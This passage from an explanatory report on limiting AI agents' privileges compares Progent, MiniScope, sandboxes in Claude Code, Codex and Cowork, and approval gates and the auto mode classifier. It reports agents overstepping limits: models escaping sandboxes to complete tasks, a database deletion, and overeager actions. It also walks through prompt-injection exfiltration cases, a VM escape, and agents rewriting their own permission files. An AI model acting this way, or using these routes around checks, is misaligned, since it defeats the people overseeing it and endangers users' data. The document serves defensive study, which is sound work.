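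Injected text might influence the policy model too, so Progent compares each new policy with the old one. An update is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other update is an expansion, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one. Because the rules are logical formulas, an SMT solver (a program that determines whether such formulas can be satisfied) can classify each update without a language model. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

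The tests of Progent against prompt injection used two collections of tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten further scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy model. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. With other models as the agent, Progent reduced task completion slightly or not at all when there was no attack, and increased it when there was one.

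A simpler defence in the same comparison asked a model which tools the task required and removed the rest. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent, and the agent completed fewer tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the defence ignoring the arguments passed to tools, which meant it had to either block a tool that the task needed or allow every use of it. This is fairly direct evidence that restricting arguments is worth the effort.

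In the main tests, though, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check never blocked an update. The low attack rates are therefore not evidence for monotonic confinement, because they depended on the policy model rarely generating a harmful rule. The first policy alone, with no updates, already cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would not have much to review.

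*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results might cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver's check largely answers this objection if there is a careful reviewer; otherwise, protection depends on how well the policy model resists those results. In tests by Shi and colleagues, again with automatic approval, three attacks on the policy model raised the success rate only slightly. That is encouraging, but real attackers would have many more attempts.

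Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as text that persuades a travel-booking agent to prefer the attacker's hotel. Shi and colleagues left two AgentDojo attacks of this kind out of their tests. The evidence behind a permitted call may also be out of date, a related problem that Zabolotnii (2026) raises in *Trust Is Not a Score*. For example, the rule above would still allow a refund for a lost parcel after it had arrived.

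Progent queries a model once to write the first policy. After each tool call, it queries the model to check whether the rules might need an update, without showing it the tool's result. If they might, Progent queries the model again to write the update. Shi and colleagues give no figures for the time or money these queries take.

### MiniScope: calculating a minimal set

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses permissions without using a language model. It starts from permissions that online services already define through OAuth, a standard that lets a user connect an app to an account without giving the app the password. The service divides access into scopes, each of which permits a set of operations, or methods. The Gmail permission levels that could have protected Yue's inbox are scopes.

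MiniScope arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy, placing each scope below any broader scope that permits all the same methods. Scope names can be misleading. In Google Calendar, a scope for reading events permits fewer methods than one for reading only public events, even though its name sounds broader.

Combining the narrowest scope for each method in a plan can grant more privilege than necessary when several scopes cover the same method, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. Suppose a plan must list orders and read an address. One scope permits listing orders and three unrelated methods, and another permits reading addresses and three more, so granting both permits eight methods. A third scope permits both required methods and four others. It is broader than either of the other scopes, but granting it alone permits only six methods.

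MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an optimization problem. For each scope v, let x(v) be 1 if the user grants it and 0 otherwise, and let cost(v) be the number of methods it permits. The solver minimizes the sum of cost(v) · x(v), provided that each method in the plan has at least one granted scope that permits it. In this example, the solver picks the third scope, which permits six methods. If the user has already granted some scopes, the solver fixes their x(v) at 1 and finds the additional scopes with the lowest total cost(v).

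The agent first submits a plan of its tool calls. MiniScope calculates the scopes they need and prompts the user to approve any that are missing. The user can allow them always, once or for this session, or refuse. MiniScope then gives the agent a temporary token. When the agent makes a call, MiniScope checks it against the granted scopes and, if it passes, forwards it with the user's real credential. For services connected this way, the agent never holds that credential, so it could not misuse one as Crane's agent did.

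Zhu and colleagues based their tests of MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and had a language model write the user requests. They measured how minimal the permissions were, how much delay MiniScope added, and how often it would interrupt a user. These tests don't show how many attacks MiniScope stops.

For comparison, they gave language models the same plans and tables and asked for the least permissive set of scopes that would suffice. The proprietary models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the solver's answer 70–83% of the time, while two open models matched it only 20–34% of the time. The proprietary models' mistakes were mostly excess permissions rather than missing ones. On plans that involved several services, GPT-5's choices permitted about 12% more methods than the solver's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's about 47% more. The solver also found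 excess permissions in six of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading emails but requested permission to change and delete them.

MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took, not counting the user's time. On plans with several services, the average rose from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds. When a language model chose the scopes instead, the average was 20.5 seconds, and each request cost about six cents more. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests led to a question for the user, depending on how cautious the user was.

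The solver's answer is "least" only according to its cost formula, which counts permanently deleting a mailbox and listing its folders as one method each. An organization trying to limit damage would want to weight deletion much more heavily, and Zhu and colleagues do allow for other formulas. A more basic limitation is that the minimum is relative to a plan written by the agent. If an injected instruction adds a deletion to the plan, the solver will find the smallest permission that includes deletion. The user then has to notice that the agent is requesting more access than the task seems to need. If the user has already granted deletion, no request will appear.

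### Who should write the policy?

Progent relies on a model to predict which calls a task needs, and MiniScope relies on the agent's own plan. The people who run a project could write its permissions instead, since they know it best. Many projects already contain instruction files for coding agents, and some of these request permissions. But an attacker can write such a file too, so *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the requests. Its system removes one permission at a time and reruns a specified task in a restricted environment. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission, and the system flags the file as suspicious.

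This method replaces opinion with evidence, but only for the tasks someone has tested. It can also mislead when either of two permissions is enough for a task. If the shop's agent can get an address from either orders or profiles, the task will succeed with only one of them removed, so each will look unnecessary even though removing both would break the task.

A model might be able to write the policy without such trial runs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks, each with a human-reviewed set of correct permissions. (*Beyond OAuth* (2026) has an unrelated benchmark with the same name.) Before each task, a model reads the instruction, looks at the environment, and proposes which files the agent may read, write and execute. Programs then check whether the agent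 can do the task under the proposed policy, and whether an attack would succeed.

The leading models often omitted permissions that the task needed while granting others that it never used, including some for sensitive files. At the shop, a model might let the agent edit the discount code but omit access to the temporary folder where the test program writes, while also letting the agent read the file that contains the database password. Telling the model to be stricter or more generous would not fix both errors.

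More reasoning didn't solve this. It made each model err more consistently in one direction, with some writing policies that were too broad and others writing policies that were too tight. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model cannot easily find everything a task needs and reject everything else in a single pass, so they split the work into two steps. The model first imagines carrying out the task and lists all the access it might need. It then checks whether the task justifies each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that tended to write overly tight policies, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

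These findings need not conflict with the success of Progent's model-written rules. Progent's model chose among a modest number of tools with descriptive names and could revise its choices later, while AuthBench requires a model to foresee every file that a chain of commands will touch. Progent's attack rates also don't measure how much else its policies allowed. A loose policy can score well against attacks if it happens to exclude the particular call the attacker wants.

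Users know best what they want, which is an argument for letting them write the rules. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026) with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for.

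One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the ten actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never proceed.

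The people with rules blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those asked to approve every action and 54% for those with a model's help. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the first two groups remained statistically reliable. Rules reduced the average number of questions from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

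Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and rules automatically allowed only 15. It is unclear why people with rules approved more than the others. The study compared whole designs, and Yan recruited some extra participants for the rules group alone after the initial random assignment, so the difference could have several causes.

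Given the categories, "ask" was often a sensible choice. The airport ride and the lounge pass both cost money, so "allow" would have permitted both and "never" would have blocked both. A rule about an action's arguments, such as one allowing only the requested ride, could have separated them, but nobody could have written it before knowing the day's tasks. None of the required actions needed private information, so "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions in that category without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

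The shop's engineers could write a few fixed rules forbidding things that no ordinary task requires, such as any use of the deployment key, and a model could write narrower rules for each task. Progent supports this arrangement by applying the fixed rules first, and no rule written for a task can allow a call that they forbid. If the model's policy is much too broad, the agent may get access it doesn't need, but the damage it can do is still limited to what the fixed rules allow. The engineers only have to name the outcomes the shop must prevent, without predicting the agent's steps. A task that does need the deployment key will fail until an engineer changes the rules.

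## Scoped workspaces and sandboxes

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, because rules about tool calls can't control what a shell command does once it is running.

An agent usually gets a scoped workspace, a set of files it may change while everything else is read-only or inaccessible. A sandbox enforces these limits on every program that runs inside it.

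### One command in a sandbox

Suppose the shop's developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, and the agent asks to run the test command. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, then runs the command inside a sandbox built from operating system features (Seatbelt on a Mac, bubblewrap on Linux).

The kernel lets the test program open the discount code and write a results file in the project folder. When the program tries to save a setting in the developer's home folder, the kernel blocks the write and returns an error. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but they can read almost the whole computer.

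If the test program starts a helper script, the same limits apply to the script and to anything the script starts, so the agent can't bypass them by putting a forbidden write inside its own program. Codex works the same way, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit Codex's limits.

A sandboxed command also has no direct internet access. It can connect only to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. The proxy checks each requested domain against lists of allowed and forbidden domains. In Claude Code, the allowed list starts empty, and the user normally has to approve the first connection to each new domain.

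When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent sees the error and may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, unless the user has disabled retries. The two tools differ in what they do if the sandbox fails. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. On a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if the sandbox can't enforce the chosen policy. Refusal seems the safer default, because a developer who believes the sandbox is on may give the agent more freedom.

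### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) concludes that a sandbox must limit both file access and network access to be effective. If the shop restricts the agent's writes to the repository but leaves the internet open, the agent can still read the developer's private keys, as Claude Code's defaults allow, and send them to a stranger. If the shop blocks the internet but lets the agent write anywhere, the agent can add a line to a file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. That line will run outside the sandbox, with full network access.

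In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the agent's own user, so defences that check for conflicts with the user's wishes could not catch it. Blocking access to either the credentials file or the outside address would have prevented the leak.

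Keeping credentials outside the sandbox altogether is safer still. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real key, and the proxy swaps in the real key only on requests to hosts the user has chosen. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex lets setup scripts use secrets while installing software, but removes the secrets before the agent starts work.

A hidden credential can't be stolen from the sandbox, but the agent may still be able to use it. If Crane's agent had found only a placeholder for the Railway token, and the proxy had replaced it with the real one on requests to Railway, the agent could still have deleted the database. The proxy therefore has to check the request as well as the destination. In Claude Code's web version, the agent holds a credential that works only with Anthropic's git proxy, which checks things such as whether the agent is pushing to the branch set for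 the session. The proxy attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub only after these checks pass.

### What an agent can damage inside its workspace

A sandbox does little to protect the workspace itself, because the agent needs to change things there. The table compares the main settings of Codex and Claude Code with those of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. It lists the three Cowork folder modes as Anthropic described them in May 2026.

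| Setting | What the agent can change without further approval | What can undo the damage |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Codex, read-only | No files | Nothing to undo |
| Codex, workspace-write | The workspace and temporary folders, except git's records and Codex's own settings | Git, for committed files |
| Codex, full access | Anything the user's account can change | Copies the agent can't reach |
| Claude Code, sandboxed commands | The working folder, a temporary folder and any added folders, except protected settings | Git, if its local records survive, or a copy on a server |
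| Cowork, read-only folder | No files in the folder | Nothing to undo |
| Cowork, read-write folder | Any file in the folder, though permanent deletion needs approval | The user's backups |
| Cowork, no-delete folder | Any file in the folder, but without deleting it | The user's backups |

Codex recommends workspace-write for folders under version control and read-only for other folders. This makes sense because git can restore any committed version of a file, meaning one saved in the project's history. It can't restore edits made since the last commit, or files excluded from version control, which often include local databases and settings. OpenAI advises developers to commit everything before giving the agent a task and to keep committing often, so they can undo its work in small steps.

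Git stores a project's history in a folder called .git inside the workspace. Codex makes the whole folder read-only, so a sandboxed agent can't erase the history, but it can't record a commit either. Claude Code protects only the settings in .git and the hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. Its agent can commit without leaving the sandbox, but a bad command could destroy the local history. A copy on a server would survive, provided the agent can't rewrite it.

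Developers sometimes check out one repository in several folders, known as worktrees, so that several agents can work in parallel. If Claude Code is working in a linked worktree, its sandbox also lets it write to most of the main repository's .git folder, because commits are recorded there. An agent assigned to one worktree could therefore damage the history that all the worktrees share.

Office files are harder to recover, since few people keep contracts and spreadsheets in git. Anthropic notes that Cowork's edition for US government agencies writes changes directly to the attached folder on disk. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises users to set up a dedicated working folder and keep backups. In every approval mode, Cowork asks before it permanently deletes a file. But neither this prompt nor the no-delete mode protects a file's contents, since an agent could replace every figure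 in a spreadsheet without deleting anything.

Cowork first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. In the current design, described in Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, new sessions run on Anthropic's servers by default, while existing desktop installations can still use the local virtual machine. In local sessions, the tools for reading and writing files now run outside the virtual machine, and the application checks their permissions itself. In cloud sessions, the agent reaches local files through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. These limits protect the rest of the computer from code the agent runs, but the agent can do as much damage to a connected folder as before.

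### Writes that reach beyond the workspace

An agent's nominal write scope is the set of files its settings let it change, and its effective write scope is everything that can change as a result. These terms apply Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority to files.

A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a link inside the workspace may lead to a folder outside it. If the software checks only the link's own path and then follows the link, the agent can write outside the workspace. Cowork's control over which folders users may attach therefore checks the final location, according to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*.

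A harder problem is a file that another program later runs with wider authority. The shop's agent may edit a build script in the repository without leaving its workspace. If the developer later runs the script from an ordinary terminal, it has the developer's full access. If the build server runs it, the script may be able to use the deployment key. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that people or tools may later run scripts, build steps, package manager hooks and shell startup files outside the sandbox.

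Designers can block the most obvious cases. Git hooks are dangerous because the developer may trigger one just by making a commit. Codex and Claude Code protect them, and in the code editor Zed the agent can't request permission to write to the .git folder. But no sandbox can block writes to every file that will later run, since writing code is the agent's job. Even the corrected discount function will eventually run on the live site. The shop has to either run new code in a sandbox too or have someone review it before it runs outside one.

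The file might instead hold the agent's own permission settings. Many coding agents keep a project's settings in the project's folder. If the shop's agent could add a rule there allowing all network traffic, the current session's sandbox might still block that traffic, but the next session would start with the wider permission. Being able to edit the file would therefore let the agent give itself any permission the file controls.

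NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, lists only three controls as mandatory: limits on network traffic, a block on writes outside the workspace, and a block on writes to agent configuration files wherever they are. The team says users should not be able to approve exceptions to the block on configuration files through the coding tool, and that people must edit those files by hand. Similarly, a user of Claude Code's sandbox can't exempt a protected settings file by adding its folder to the writable list, and can remove the protection only by turning off file isolation altogether.

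This protection still depends on the software identifying every relevant file. Anthropic offers a separate sandbox runtime that can enclose all of Claude Code, including the file tools and helper programs that its built-in sandbox does not cover. Claude Code then needs write access to its own configuration folders. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* tells users to deny writes to the parts that could add hooks or permission rules, because these could take effect without a sandbox at the next launch. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only when it starts, so it does not protect configuration in a repository that the agent creates or downloads later.

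An attacker may be able to supply the settings without the agent's help. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on material from a newly opened project before the user had agreed to trust the project. In one case, a project's settings could run a command as soon as the developer started Claude Code. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running such configuration.

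A read-only agent can still cause changes if a person follows its advice. Suppose the shop asks one to find out why the customer database is slow. It recommends deleting a table that looks unused, and the developer runs the command. The table contains last year's orders. The agent caused the deletion through the developer's write permission, just as Bob could learn the contents of a password file because Alice was willing to send them.

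A sandbox is unlikely to help when a developer runs a harmful command suggested by a read-only agent, because commands that a person types usually run outside the sandbox, even at Claude Code's own shell prompt. NVIDIA's guidance leaves the risk from inaccurate or manipulated output to the user. Read-only access is still a substantial protection, because nothing changes until a person acts, and that person may notice the error. But the agent's blast radius is not zero, and if the developer tends to paste in whatever the agent suggests, it is closer to that of the developer's own account. Trying the command on a copy of the database first would reduce the blast radius.

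### An allowed domain that accepts uploads

Network limits have an equivalent problem, which Anthropic learned about from an outside report. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the proxy allowed traffic to them. Customers could also upload files to those servers. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy let the traffic through because its destination was approved.

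The data got out even though the sandbox enforced its policy correctly, because approving one address also allowed the agent to upload files to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now recommends treating it as a grant of capabilities, since allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach through it.

The fix was a new proxy that inspects requests and passes traffic to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the credential issued to that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. The earlier limit applied to the wrong detail of the action, because contacting Anthropic's servers was safe only when using the customer's own account. Limiting a support agent's emails to the person who wrote in has a similar flaw, since that person might be the attacker.

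Most proxies in use perform fewer checks. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic and relies on the domain name the command supplies. Anthropic warns that allowing access to a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak, and that a program may be able to disguise which server it is contacting. OpenAI notes that its domain rules control where traffic goes but can't establish that a destination is trustworthy.

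OpenAI (2026) has published part of its policy for using Codex inside the company. The policy allows a short list of domains, blocks a well-known text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. One entry covers every address under openai.com. Anthropic's experience suggests that a reviewer should ask what each service at those addresses can accept, store or publish, and for whom.

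The risk of adding a domain to an allowlist depends partly on whether the site accepts data from the agent. A site that only serves public documentation is fairly safe, although its pages may contain injected instructions. A code-hosting site accepts uploads, comments and new projects, so allowing it for an agent that can read private files comes close to letting the agent publish those files.

### Flaws in the sandbox itself

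The sandboxes described so far worked as configured, but sandboxes can also have flaws. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Cowork's virtual machine could access only the user's chosen workspace and one settings folder. Two months later, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that on Macs the whole disk was shared with the virtual machine, with write access. The software hid the disk from every account in the virtual machine except the administrator's.

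The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) describes a test in which researchers connected one folder and sent a short message. The agent used a known flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to gain administrator rights, then read and changed files across the Mac without any permission prompt. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people had been running local sessions on Macs. Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix. Cloud sessions avoid the problem, but people who still run Cowork locally remain exposed.

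The nominal scope was one folder, but the kernel flaw extended access to the user's whole account. If Cowork had shared only the connected folder with the virtual machine, administrator rights inside it would not have exposed the other files. An engineer who estimates the blast radius should therefore ask what would be exposed if any one barrier failed.

Anthropic concluded from its earlier incidents that widely used components held up, while the parts it had built itself failed. The Cowork flaw fits this only partly, because it combined an error in widely used software with Anthropic's decision to share the disk. The agent in the test was acting for researchers who wanted it to escape, but an escape may not require hostile intent. Anthropic has also seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

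### Fewer interruptions, and what they cost

The main benefit developers notice is fewer interruptions from the agent. In Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cursor found that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The figures are hard to compare because the companies counted different events and the tools may have asked about different things to begin with.

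Neither figure measures safety, since a tool could eliminate prompts entirely by approving everything. The argument for the sandbox is that commands it allows without a prompt can do only limited damage, and that people may pay more attention to the few prompts that remain. The 84% shows how much routine approval a sandbox can replace. Testing whether the sandbox also prevents harm would require counting accidents and successful attacks with and without it.

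Sandboxes also take work to set up. Claude Code's is off by default. It needs little preparation on a Mac, but on Linux the user has to install extra packages and sometimes change a security setting. On Windows, it runs only inside a Linux environment. Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, take more effort, and Anthropic rates a full virtual machine as the most laborious option. A small business may well settle for the built-in sandbox, even though it leaves the agent's file tools and outside helper programs to other controls.

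Some legitimate tasks fail inside the boundary. Most database programs don't use the proxy, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even when the user has allowed the host. The container tool Docker doesn't work there either. These limits could accidentally protect the shop's customer database, but they would also block a test that needs its own harmless database.

Developers can exempt such a command from the sandbox, and it then runs with their full access. If the command takes its instructions from a file in the workspace, the agent can edit that file and have the command carry out the new instructions outside the sandbox. Allowing access to only the folder or domain that the task needs is usually safer, but that won't help with a tool that is incompatible with the sandbox.

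Isolation also makes the agent harder for companies to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which checks employees' computers for suspicious activity, but it can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine or in sessions on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic lets administrators export records of what the agent did, but concedes that retrieving logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring.

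Records from the harness can show what the user asked for, while ordinary security software might show only that a process changed a file. OpenAI's security team combines its endpoint alerts with Codex logs of the user's request, the tool results, and the approval and network decisions. A separate AI agent uses them to help distinguish expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs investigation. But if the command-line version of Codex runs in a sandbox with network access turned off, it can't send its logs to the security team's server unless the company opens a route for them.

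## Approval gates for destructive and external actions

Some tasks require actions that a sandbox blocks. The shop's agent may have to email a customer or publish a fix, but an agent with permission to send email could send the wrong message. An approval gate holds such an action until a person or a separate model has reviewed it. An agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, so the shop first has to decide which ones are worth delaying.

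### Which actions to gate

A workable rule is to require approval for an action if a mistake would do serious harm and at least one of these conditions also holds: the organization can't reverse the action, the action reaches someone outside the organization, or it changes something that other people share.

A force-push to a shared branch should require approval. Git normally refuses an upload that would discard commits already on the server. A force-push overrides that refusal and replaces the server's branch with the agent's version, so it can remove colleagues' work. Somebody may still have the old commits on a laptop, but the loss has to be noticed before anyone can restore them. If the agent created the branch this morning and nobody else uses it, the same command is harmless.

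Nobody can reliably recall a sent email, and it may reach an outsider. An email that promises a refund or contains customer data clearly qualifies for an approval gate. But the shop's support agent sends emails all day, and if every one needed approval, staff would stop reading the prompts. The shop could gate only unusual emails, such as those with an attachment or several recipients. It could also hold each email in an outbox for ten minutes so that staff can cancel it, which removes part of the reason for a gate.

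The rule mentions expense because some irreversible actions do little harm. If an agent deletes a scratch file it made for its own use, the deletion may be permanent, because temporary files are rarely under version control, but nobody will miss the file. A rule that covered every irreversible action would make the developer approve this deletion. Skipping approval is safe only if the agent is right that the file is a scratch file, and agents can misjudge what they are deleting. The agent at PocketOS apparently thought that its deletion would affect only staging.

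Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of about a million tool calls by agents using Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. If the shop's agents are similar, a gate on such actions would hold about 80 of every 10,000 calls for approval. The estimate is rough because a model classified the calls and judged each one in isolation.

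Claude Code's auto mode follows a similar rule. Anthropic says it blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. By default, the agent may push ordinary commits to the main branch of the repository it is working in, but may force-push only if the user specifically asks. Developers can easily revert an ordinary push, so this default suits most projects. It would not suit the online shop if the shop's build server still publishes the repository every night, because a push to the main branch would go live within a day.

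### How people answer permission prompts

The traditional gate is a prompt that shows a command and waits for a click. Users approve 97% of these prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that people are willing to refuse requests they have an opinion about.

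Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after seeing many of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) explains it with earlier research, which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Both apply to a developer who is thinking about a bug while an agent asks for permission to list a folder.

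Even a user who reads an approval prompt carefully may not have enough information to judge it. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problems described in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both.

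Many people bypass the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node command, which allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python", and one person always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex in its unrestricted "yolo" mode. So prompting too often can leave users with less protection than prompting rarely.

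Users can approve more actions automatically as they gain experience and still oversee the agent. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This is reasonable for code edits, which they can reverse, but once the agent has sent an email, it is too late to interrupt.

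### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic directly measured how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

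The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed 116 commands, of which the testers caught six, or about 5%. Adding the testers' decisions as a second check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline fits approval fatigue, although the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

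The artificial setting probably made people look worse than they would be at work, because paid testers were not protecting their own code and had little reason to worry about a vendor's test machine. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The commands were clearly dangerous, which suits a model that judges commands by their text. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

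Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, where it also claimed that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for any of these points to explain easily, but the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

People did much better in Ting Yan's experiment, where those who had to review every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. But supervising the assistant was their only job, and they saw just 18 prompts, all about everyday matters. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions mattered most. They suggest that human review can be fairly useful or nearly worthless, depending on how many decisions reviewers must make and how the gate presents them.

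Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the percentages don't measure how often either mode leads to harm across all sessions.

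### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, a model called a classifier judges actions. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. It has since become the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The harness applies the user's deny and ask rules before it runs the classifier, so a classifier that approves too much can't override them. The harness ignores any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because that rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

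It then sorts the remaining actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, run immediately. Actions that match one of the user's narrow allow rules do too.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because a developer can review and reverse them with git.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

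The classifier first runs a fast check that outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the check flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff. The fast pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also let more real problems through. Of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the fast pass missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%.

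The classifier missed nine of only 52 overeager actions, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that someone noticed, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later. It leaves out overeager actions that looked innocent enough to escape notice, and a classifier might find those harder to catch.

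The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results, which may contain injected instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier became worse at judging overeager actions. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

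With this design, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts about the environment, such as the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

Auto mode has hard and soft rules. No user instruction can override a hard rule, and the built-in hard rule forbids sending private data to outsiders. A soft rule, such as the one against force-pushes, allows an action if the user has specifically described it. For example, the user must ask to force-push the branch, because a general request to clean up the repository does not authorize a force-push. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud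 account.

The classifier also checks any work the agent passes to a sub-agent. Inside the sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would look authorized.

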